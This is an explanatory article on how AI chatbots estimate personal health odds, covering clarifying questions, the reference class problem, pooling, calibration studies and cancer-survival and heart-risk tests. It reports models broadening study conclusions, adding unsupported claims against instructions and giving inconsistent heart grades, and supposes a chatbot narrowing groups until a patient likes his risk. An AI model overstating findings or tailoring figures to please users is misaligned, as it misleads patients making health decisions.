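Two other users were given a description of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That user was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the pair as evidence that models respond inconsistently to similar messages. But sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so its absence from one message could explain the different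 advice. GPT-4o could have asked that user how the headache began.

These were 2024 models, and the participants were acting. Unlike real patients, they could reread their symptoms but couldn't feel them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers scored 5,657 of them with and without the health facts that the same users had revealed in earlier chats. High-risk answers were 1.35 to 1.64 times as common when the scoring included those facts. Fitness answers looked among the safest without the facts but were among the most likely to become high-risk with them. A model with access to earlier chats should check them before asking the user to repeat anything.

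### When to ask before answering

A reasonable rule is to ask first if a plausible reply would move the figure enough to change the person's decision. Otherwise the model should answer and state what it assumed. The rule is a simple version of what decision theorists call the value of information, which M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply to AI assistants:

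Value of asking = (best expected result after hearing the reply, averaged over possible replies) − (best expected result without asking)

Suppose a woman asks for her ten-year risk of a heart attack because she is deciding whether to take a drug. For simplicity, assume the drug would certainly prevent a heart attack, taking it is a burden of 1 unit, and a heart attack is a harm of 10 units. She should then take the drug if her risk is above 10%. The model doesn't know whether she smokes, but one in five women like her does. The table uses two invented sets of rates.

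| | Smoking could change the decision | Smoking can't change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if she doesn't smoke | 6% | 4% |
| Risk if she smokes | 14% | 8% |
| Average risk | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Expected cost without asking | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Expected cost after asking | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Value of asking | 0.08 | 0 |

With the first set of rates, a woman who hears only the average will skip the drug, with an expected loss of 0.76 units. If she first tells the model whether she smokes, she will skip the drug as a non-smoker, with an expected loss of 0.6, or take it as a smoker, with a loss of 1. The average is then 0.68. Asking about smoking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.08 units, or 8% of the burden of taking the drug for ten years, which far outweighs the effort of answering. With the second set, smoking doubles her risk, but she should skip the drug whether or not she smokes,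 so asking doesn't improve this decision.

She might still care whether her risk is 4% or 8%. The model could give her both figures without asking, but this quickly becomes impractical, since five missing yes-or-no facts would produce 32 figures. The model also can't apply the rule without some idea of her decision, so the best first question is often what she is trying to decide. An unlikely answer should still count as plausible. Most headaches aren't brain haemorrhages, but the model should ask about sudden onset because missing one is so dangerous.

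Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that also subtracts the burden of asking and replying from the expected value of a question. It asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. In a household-planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, simulated users could correct a wrong answer, and the assistant often calculated that asking first was no better than answering and waiting for a correction.

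Someone asking for odds can correct the model's assumptions only if they can see them. A woman who hears "7.6%" can't tell that the figure mixes smokers with non-smokers. If the model says so, she can reply that she doesn't smoke and get a better number. This won't help if the first figure frightens her into closing the chat, which is a reason to ask questions before giving a figure when the replies could change it a lot.

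OpenAI's published rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, involve a similar trade-off. Under these rules, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. On trivial points, it should state its assumptions so the user can correct them. Usually it should attempt an answer and say what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the request is too unclear.

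### The cost of too many questions

People will accept questions about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people asked about their own concerns. In one, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that spent four turns asking questions before it answered. But when the questions appeared inside long answers, only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions".

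In the largest study, 130 people each tried an ordinary Gemini model, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, and a version designed to ask them. They found the second version more helpful and better tailored to them. Its conversations averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary model, and people had no clear preference on ease, efficiency or which they would use next time. The version that asked questions also put its answers in a separate column, so the layout may have contributed to its higher ratings. The ratings measure what people liked, and asking more questions could please them without making the answers more accurate.

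Better questions can reduce the burden. M R and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it for uncovering hidden details through questions to a simulated user. When 76 people used it to recreate reference images, they got closer matches than with the untrained model, with fewer questions and in less time. Users can see at once when an image is wrong, but they can't tell from a percentage whether the model asked the right questions.

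## Choosing which group to count from

In an invented example, a man about to have an operation asks for his chance of a serious complication within 30 days. A national register lists 10,000 patients who had the operation, and 800 of them (8%) had such a complication. Only 25 of the 10,000 closely match him in age, weight and other illnesses, and 5 of those 25 (20%) had one.

The 25 patients resemble him more, but if one more or one fewer of them had had the outcome, their rate would have been 24% or 16%. The 95% interval for their rate, which allows for this kind of chance variation, is about 9% to 39%. The interval for the whole register is much narrower, 7.5% to 8.5%, but most of those patients are unlike him.

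Matching a person on more features quickly shrinks the comparison group. If each yes-or-no feature halves the group, nine features cut 10,000 patients to about 20. Requiring an exact match in every respect would leave none, so someone has to decide which differences to accept.

### Rules for picking one group

Reichenbach thought the choice of group was obvious, and his rule was to take "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), a blog post, quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, who belongs to both the group of forty-year-old men and the group of people with tuberculosis.

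Under this rule, the surgical patient's chance is 20% if 25 patients are enough for a reliable statistic, and 8% if they aren't. The rule also gives no answer when neither group contains the other, as with men of forty and people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach advised collecting data on people who belong to both groups, but that is little help to someone whose operation is next week. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a reasonable conclusion is often possible without those data.

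Counts can sometimes settle a question that rates leave open. Roth and Tolbert discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so his chance of having paid could be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is counted as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert use the case to show that the statistics give no single answer, but in this example the counts prove that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so at least one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is. Published rates rarely allow this kind of deduction, but it is worth checking the counts before concluding that there is no single answer.

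The philosopher Henry Kyburg made Reichenbach's rule more exact. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013, first written in the 1980s) describes a program that applies Kyburg's rules. Each group gets an interval rather than a single rate, and two groups conflict unless one group's interval lies inside the other's.

- If the groups agree, use the tighter interval.
- If they conflict and one group contains the other, use the smaller group.
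- If they conflict and neither contains the other, use neither and look for a third source.

The surgical patient's two intervals don't overlap, so under the rules his estimated risk comes from his 25 close matches and is 9% to 39%. If four of the 25 had had the complication instead of five, their interval would have been about 6% to 35%. The register's interval lies inside that range, so his estimate would have come from the register and been about 8%. Using 99% intervals instead of 95% ones would have had the same effect. An estimate shouldn't depend so heavily on one patient or on a statistical convention.

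When neither group contains the other, Loui's third source is often a formula that combines their rates, *x* and *y*:

Combined rate = *xy* / (1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*)

The formula for combining two groups' rates gives 50% for the 10% and 90% in Venn's Madeira example, which seems reasonable. But if 8% of all patients have a complication, compared with 5% of women and 10% of smokers, it gives a woman who smokes a risk of 0.6%, far below either group's rate. This happens because the formula starts from 50%, so combining two rates below 50% produces an even lower one. Starting from the 8% average instead, and still assuming that the two features act independently, gives about 6%. Loui says that direct information about people who belong to both groups should come first, and the formula is a poor substitute for it when the outcome is rare.

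Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, focused on statistical relevance, or whether a factor changes the probability of an outcome. Salmon wanted a reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not change the rate. Once a group meets that standard, there is no need to match on more factors. If eye colour makes no difference to complications, leaving it out keeps the group larger without changing the rate.

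Nobody can test every possible division with a finite number of cases, so Salmon's rule can show that a group is too mixed but not that it is homogeneous. Testing even one division can take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a feature raises the complication rate from 8% to 12%, researchers need about 880 patients with the feature and 880 without it. The register could provide that many for a common feature, but the group of 25 close matches is far too small.

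### Pooling the narrow and broad groups

Statisticians often combine the two groups instead of choosing between them, a method called partial pooling. They treat the broad rate as if it came from a limited number of extra patients, then add those to the close matches. If the register's 8% counts as 100 patients, it contributes 8 complications. Adding the 5 complications among 25 matches gives 13 out of 125, or 10.4%, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 16%.

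The answer depends on the weight. The last column of the table shows how far small groups' true rates would typically have to differ from 8% to justify each weight.

| Weight given to the register | Calculation | Estimate | Typical difference from 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 patients | 7/50 | 14.0% | 5.3 points |
| 50 patients | 9/75 | 12.0% | 3.8 points |
| 100 patients | 13/125 | 10.4% | 2.7 points |
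| 400 patients | 37/425 | 8.7% | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 patients | 805/10,025 | 8.0% | 0.3 points |

Giving the register its full weight of 10,000 would practically ignore the close matches. A large register measures the average patient's risk precisely, but its size doesn't indicate how similar this man is to the average patient. The right weight depends on how much true rates vary between small groups. If they all lie close to 8%, the 20% among his matches was probably mostly luck, and the register should get a large weight. If they vary widely, it should get a small one. In the usual model, the weight is (0.08 × 0.92 / variance of those true rates) − 1.

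An analyst can estimate that variation by dividing the register into many groups of 25 similar patients. If every group had a true rate of 8%, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the true rates varied by the amount that justifies a weight of 100, the standard deviation would be 6.0 points. The difference is small, so the estimate needs hundreds of groups. A chatbot that has only the two published rates can't do this calculation. It would be more honest for it to give a range of about 9% to 14%, for weights between 400 and 25, than to choose a weight of 100 because it is a round number.

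Pooling also assumes that we have no reason to think the man's group is unusual. If the complication is bleeding and he takes a blood thinner, pulling his estimate towards the average could hide a real danger. The estimate also depends on which broad group someone chooses. If the broad rate came from patients over 70 and was 15%, the same weight of 100 would give him an estimate of 16%.

### Finding a separate group for each person

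Huang and Juba (2025), in *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution*, use a program that searches, for each new person, for both a group that includes them and a simple rule that predicts outcomes well within that group. The rule typically uses about two features, so a doctor can follow it. This can work because some features matter only in certain groups, which earlier research cited by Huang and Juba found for gastrointestinal cancer.

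A search for a group with an accurate prediction rule normally needs a minimum group size, because some rule will always fit a single person perfectly. Huang and Juba limit the search to groups on one side of a flat boundary through the data. On standard medical datasets, their method was generally much more accurate than a single simple rule for everyone, and about as accurate as logistic regression.

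The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It holds only for data with certain regular shapes, and it allows an error that grows with the fourth root of the best achievable error. If the best possible method made one mistake in 10,000 cases, the guarantee would allow on the order of one in ten. The method also predicts yes or no, so it wouldn't give the surgical patient a percentage. And it picks the group in which a simple rule works best, which may not be the group most like him.

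### Checking whether a figure applies

A published figure often comes from another country, decade or kind of patient. Medical guideline panels judge such mismatches using GRADE, a formal system for rating how certain evidence is. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available studies, whether in the population, treatment, comparison or outcome. A panel lowers its rating only if the mismatch is likely to change the size of the effect substantially.

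The checklist below adapts this approach to a question about one person's chances.

| Check | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Did the cases come from somewhere like the place where the person lives or will have treatment? | A national IVF average may not fit one clinic. |
| Date | What has changed since then? | A virus may have mutated since the trials. |
| Treatment | Did those patients get what this person would get now? | Patients in older multiple sclerosis studies had fewer treatments available. |
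| Eligibility | Who could enter the data, and who did? | A trial open to many kinds of patients may have enrolled only low-risk ones, and court statistics can miss settled cases. |
| Measurement | What did the researchers count, and for how long? | They may have measured a blood marker instead of illness, or stopped after a year. |

Any of these can make a sound figure useless. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid. Then the omicron variant emerged with changes in the part of the virus that the antibodies attack, and laboratory tests found that the treatments worked much less well against it. Nobody had run trials with the new variants, but a World Health Organization panel recommended strongly against the treatments. The death rates from the earlier trials were still correct for patients infected with the earlier virus.

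GRADE allows fairly wide differences in age, ethnicity and other illnesses because, as Guyatt and colleagues explain, a patient's starting risk seldom changes a treatment's *relative* effect. But the absolute risk in one group may not apply to a patient outside it. A drug that prevents a third of heart attacks may lower one patient's risk from 3% to 2% and a sicker patient's from 12% to 8%, so telling the sicker patient that their risk is 3% would be badly wrong. When someone asks for their own odds, the group used to estimate their starting risk needs to match them more closely than the group used to estimate the treatment's effect.

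A model can still answer when the group doesn't match the person. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of heart valves for patients on dialysis, where direct studies provided little evidence about bleeding. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers turned to five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other kinds of patients. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6 times. Even after rating this evidence lower because the patients differed, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would increase bleeding.

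### Picking the group that suits the answer

Forecasters have argued about the choice of group for decades. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team estimating how long it will take to write a curriculum. The team takes the inside view when it considers the details of its own project, and the outside view, also called reference class forecasting, when it looks at how long past teams took.

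The outside view can correct optimism, though not always by enough. In 2004 the planners of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup compared it with past projects and calculated an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. The line eventually cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005), who writes about AI risk, objected to using the method to predict when advanced AI would arrive. He thought the method required nearly interchangeable past cases, and that people tend to choose looser analogies after deciding what the result should be. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

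Yudkowsky later called the problem "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One commenter had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with perhaps four earlier jumps in growth, including farming and industry, and made a rather different prediction. Each prediction depended almost entirely on the choice of reference class.

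Yudkowsky's requirement is too strict for most medical questions, because survival rates are useful even though patients are never interchangeable. A more workable test is whether the new case resembles the past cases at least as much as they resemble each other. An ordinary surgical patient passes this test, but a future technology compared with four events spread over 600 million years probably doesn't.

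Patients can also argue for whichever reference class gives the answer they want. A man told that his risk is 20% may reply that he has never smoked and walks every day, and a chatbot could keep narrowing the group until he likes the answer. It would be better for the chatbot to choose the relevant features before looking up any rates. If the rate for another reasonable group would change his decision, the chatbot should give him that rate too.

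### How language models widen the group

A language model can also leave out the group a finding applies to when it summarises a study. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping the quantity or the specific group, as in "parental warmth is protective", by changing the past tense to the present, or by turning a finding into a recommendation.

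One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or basal insulin. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, which a patient would need to judge whether the result applied to her.

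The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. In the last column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
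| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in summaries by LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not in those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. But Claude 3.7's rate of 40% is double that of the original texts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which did differ significantly, so the evidence that Claude is an exception looks weak. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for other doctors.

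These figures measure wording rather than medical errors, so changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening even if the result still holds. Grawitch replies in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. That objection is fair for someone who wants the gist of a paper, but someone asking about their own chances needs the omitted details because those details define the reference class.

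Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, but later research suggests the same. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely 18 research findings applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". When findings were worded broadly and in the present tense, biomedical researchers rated them about half a point lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher and DeepSeek half a point higher. When asked how to report a significant finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses, while 6% of the people did. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as did most people.

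Models also add unsupported claims when their instructions forbid it. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize the records of 200 clinical trials using nothing else. On a scale where 3 means fully faithful, the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, the lowest of six scores. Only one person scored them, on a sample of 51. An unsupported claim also doesn't always widen the group a finding covers.

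A model that answers from memory may also be less accurate about who shouldn't take a drug than about what the drug treats. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports this gap in small open models, and a matching gap in what prose sources, including journal abstracts, cover. The match is only a correlation, and larger models may do better. But official US drug labels didn't have the gap, so a model checking whether a drug's results apply to someone should read the label.

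## Where the number should come from

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with stage 3 lung cancer asks a chatbot how likely she is to be alive in five years. Once it is clear what she is asking and which patients to count, the chatbot can give a published survival rate, make its own estimate from her description, or run a calculator that researchers have tested on other patients.

She can check a published rate, and a chatbot that looks one up can tell her who the patients were and when they had the disease. But most published rates divide patients by only a few features, such as the type of cancer and its stage, so the figure would ignore her general fitness and the genetics of her tumour. A rate that the model recalls from its training has the same weakness and often comes without a description of the patients it covers, so there is little reason for a chatbot that can search the web to rely on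 memory.

The model can make its own estimate even for a condition that has no calculator, and that estimate can take account of anything she mentions. But it doesn't come from any particular group of patients, so the main reason to trust it would be evidence that similar estimates have been accurate.

A tested calculator has such a record and uses more features than most published rates do. But it may not cover her, and good prediction models can disagree widely about one patient, as the ovarian tumour models did.

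### Cancer survival from a written description

Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, tested language models' own survival estimates in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026). The patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer and came from two cohorts. One was from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset of patients whose tumours had genetic sequencing. The other was from the private records of Providence, a network of 51 hospitals in seven US states.

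The team turned each patient's record into a paragraph that included details such as age, smoking, stage, spread and mutations. It then told the language model to act as an expert oncologist and give the patient's chance of being alive at six-month intervals from now to ten years ahead, 21 points in all. The team calculated an expected survival time from those chances. It tried nine OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July 2026, for the main results.

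The team compared GPT-5.6-Sol with random survival forests, prediction models that each combine 1,000 decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each cohort, using 80% of the patients, and tested both methods on the rest, 5,010 patients in MSK-CHORD and 18,208 at Providence. The forests had an advantage because they had trained on patients from the same cohorts, while GPT-5.6-Sol had no training on either. A public calculator wouldn't have that advantage at a new hospital.

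The table gives the average error in predicted survival time for five of the ten comparisons.

| Cancer and cohort | GPT-5.6-Sol, error in years | Forest, error in years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 | 16% lower |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 | 6% higher |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 | 9% higher |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 | 4.32 | 9% higher |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 | 18% higher |

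These results are impressive for a general-purpose model, but both methods make large errors. Among the MSK-CHORD lung patients, the recorded time until death or last contact averaged 2.5 years, and the average error was almost as long. A woman who gets an estimate of "about three years" from either method should expect the true figure to be quite different.

The errors are also partly estimates. Only 35% of the prostate patients in MSK-CHORD had died by the end of the data, so the team estimated the others' survival times from the pattern among the training patients. The 95% intervals for the two prostate errors overlap slightly, so GPT-5.6-Sol's lead there is uncertain. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also mention a lower error for breast cancer at Providence, but only 16% of those patients had died, and the team treats that error as a lower bound.

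### Close on average, weaker at telling people apart

GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both cohorts. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where its error was lower, it put about 75 of every 100 comparable pairs of patients in the right order (c-index 0.75), compared with about 82 for the forest (c-index 0.82). The intervals for these two figures don't overlap.

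An invented example with four patients shows how a method can have a smaller error and a worse ranking.

| Patient | Actual survival | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| B | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| C | 6 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| D | 8 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| Average error | | 2 years | 3 years |
| c-index | | 0.5 | 1 |

The first method predicts the average for everyone and is never off by more than three years, but it can't distinguish patient A from patient D. The second ranks all four patients correctly but is always three years too high. Subtracting three years from each of its predictions would make them exact, whereas applying the same correction to all of the first method's predictions wouldn't improve its ranking. The real prostate results were similar but less extreme, with the forest consistently overestimating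 survival and GPT-5.6-Sol consistently underestimating it.

The team also tested how much the extra details helped. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol had a c-index of 0.70 when given only the stage and whether the disease had progressed, and 0.72 when given all the details. The forest improved more, from 0.70 to 0.76. A language model that gains so little from a full description isn't much better than a published rate for the patient's stage. At Providence the details helped both methods more, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's c-index from 0.62 to 0.71 and the forest's from 0.64 to 0.75. So the woman with lung cancer may or may not get a more personal answer by describing her case in detail.

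She would also have to supply those details. The study's descriptions included up to 23 genes, which most patients wouldn't think to type in even if they knew them.

### Checking the calibration claim

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues give conflicting accounts of GPT-5.6-Sol's calibration. They write in the results that the model failed the calibration test for every cancer in both cohorts, but in the discussion that it was well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence. Their supplementary table supports the results section.

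The test, called D-calibration, checks whether deaths are spread evenly across the range of predicted survival probabilities. For example, about a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of still being alive is between 90% and 100%. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure. GPT-5.6-Sol failed all ten comparisons, with a p-value of 0.01 for breast cancer in MSK-CHORD and below 0.001 in the other nine. The forest passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD and for pancreatic cancer at Providence, and failed the other four comparisons.

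A p-value doesn't measure how far off the predictions were. With 9,280 breast cancer patients at Providence, a method could fail the test because of a gap too small to matter. But sample size can't explain the MSK-CHORD results, because the forest passed the test on the same patients.

The average survival curves are more useful to a patient because they show whether the predictions are too high or too low. GPT-5.6-Sol's curves stayed closest to actual survival for about the first three years in MSK-CHORD and five years at Providence. After that, they tended to be too pessimistic. A low estimate of ten-year survival is therefore more doubtful than a low estimate for next year.

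### One man's heart grades

In January 2026 a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT access to ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for a simple score for his heart health and got an F, according to his column, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. He kept asking the same question, and the answers ranged from F to B.

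His doctor disagreed with the F and put his risk of a heart attack so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

Part of the problem was that ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. A proper measurement needs a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates can run low, by 13% on average. The columnist's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his heart. It had his blood pressure and cholesterol, which standard heart-risk calculators use, but gave them less weight.

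Anthropic's Claude gave him a C, and later answers ranged from C to B−. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently between conversations. OpenAI was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Both companies said their products can't replace a doctor or provide a diagnosis.

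GPT-5.6-Sol was much steadier in the survival study. When the team asked it about the MSK-CHORD patients three times, each patient's predicted survival typically varied by about 0.23 years, or three months, on a scale from zero to ten years. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain this:

- The survival study gave the model the same short description each time. ChatGPT had to pick from ten years of data, and sometimes it left out the man's age or his recent blood tests.
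- The survival question had a precise meaning. A grade for heart health has no agreed scale, so the model could set a different standard each time.
- The survival figure is an average over thousands of patients and could hide a few large swings. The columnist was one person, and he had a reason to keep asking.
- GPT-5.6-Sol came out six months after the columnist's test.

The first two seem the most important because they suggest a remedy. A chatbot would probably give more consistent estimates if it first listed the facts it would use and then estimated a defined outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol gave nearly the same answers each time and was too pessimistic about long-term survival.

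### Heart-disease risk with and without a formula

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) separated the steps that the Apple Watch test combined. They wrote notes for 30 invented patients, in Portuguese and English, and gave them to eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had to extract the risk factors, estimate the patient's ten-year risk with a European formula called SCORE2, and sort the patient into one of three risk categories. The models had to work from memory, without a calculator.

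The models extracted the six inputs, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, almost perfectly, but their risk estimates were off by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on average, and usually too low. Errors of that size can change the advice, because the risk categories for people in their fifties and sixties divide at 5% and 10%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a number for all 40 notes that SCORE2 covered, but in about a quarter to a third of these, the category they chose didn't match their own number.

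The team then took the inputs that the models had extracted and entered them into a spreadsheet with the real formula. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the expert panel and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' own categories had scored between 0.15 and 0.61. With the spreadsheet, every model scored between 0.85 and 0.90. The weakest model improved the most and ended up about level with the best.

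This is strong evidence for letting a model read the notes and a formula do the arithmetic. It doesn't show that the final figures were accurate about anyone's heart, because the patients were invented and the experts applied the same guidelines. The models also did fairly well compared with humans, scoring from 0.40 to 0.69 across all 30 patients, while eight doctors scored 0.52.

*Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024) used data from real patients. In a Korean cohort, GPT-4's estimates had an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.674 and 0.675 for two standard risk scores. Among 47,468 people in the UK Biobank, GPT-4 reached 0.725 and the standard scores reached 0.733 and 0.728. GPT-4 therefore ranked people by risk nearly as well as the standard scores did. But AUC measures only ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were twice as high. Zambrano Chaves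 and colleagues point out that others found poor calibration on the same task with an earlier version of ChatGPT. That version also gave noticeably different risks for the same made-up patients when researchers asked it five times.

### Older models and overconfidence

Good ranking with poor calibration was already a familiar pattern. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) built a test called folktexts from US census data. They gave sixteen models ten facts about a person, such as age and education, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of asking it for a percentage. The prompt said that the people were US residents in 2018, because a score can't in general be calibrated for several populations at once.

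Most of the language models ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million census records. The best reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the regression, though a stronger method based on decision trees reached 0.90. The language models were much worse calibrated. The average gap between a model's scores and the actual rates was between 14 and 63 percentage points, compared with 3 for the regression and almost none for the tree method. The basic version of Gemma 2B, which gave nearly everyone the same score, had the smallest gap of the sixteen language models but the worst ranking.

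Training a model to follow instructions, as companies do for chatbots, generally made calibration worse. The basic and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 70B both had an AUC of 0.86, but the basic version gave cautious scores, while the instruction-trained version gave many close to 0 or 100%. The calibration gap was 20 points for the basic version and 27 for the instruction-trained one. These models are now old, and the probability of the next word isn't the same as a percentage that a chatbot writes out. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a confident answer is well founded.

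*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity ranked the women by risk with an AUC of up to 0.83, about as well as ordinary prediction models. But when the models had to answer "high" or "low", they answered "high" for 51–72% of the women who didn't develop diabetes.

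"High" has no fixed meaning unless someone says how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for "high" should be 1 in 21, or about 5%, and if the reverse is true, it should be 20 in 21, or about 95%. Liu, Ding and colleagues gave the models such ratios in three different wordings. Only two of the twelve combinations of model and wording shifted in the right direction both when misses were worse and when false alarms were worse. The models were small or old and had to answer immediately, so newer ones that reason first may do better. Either way, a woman who hears "high risk" from a chatbot should ask for the percentage.

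### Why a count of simulated futures is not a real rate

Some newer systems seem to solve the reference class problem by generating as many similar patients as needed. Researchers train a model on millions of health records until it can continue a patient's record with plausible diagnoses, tests and hospital stays. To estimate the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the system generates, say, 100 possible futures and counts how many include a return. If 60 do, it reports a 60% risk.

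Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns against reading this figure as a real-world probability. The 100 futures are outputs of one model, and generating more reduces only the random variation. With 100 futures, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, and with 10,000 it runs from 59% to 61%. The narrower interval still describes only what the model tends to generate. If the training records missed patients who returned to a different hospital, the model would generate too few returns, and generating more futures would not correct the error.

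Counting outcomes in simulated futures also works poorly when the outcome is rare. Suppose an outcome affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a patient has ten times that risk, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that none of 100 simulated futures includes the outcome is 0.999 to the power of 100, so about 90% of the time the system would report a risk of zero, as it would for nearly everyone else. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) proposes adding up the probabilities that the model gives the outcome along each future, instead of counting whether it occurs. This gives finer estimates from fewer futures, but it can't correct a model that has learned the wrong rates.

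Simulated rates can still be accurate. In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), the ratio of observed to expected events was close to 1 for all the events selected for testing, without any later correction. But the researchers could know this only by comparing the simulations with real patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), which presents a newer model of this type, says such models still need to be validated and calibrated in local settings and in clinically meaningful subgroups.

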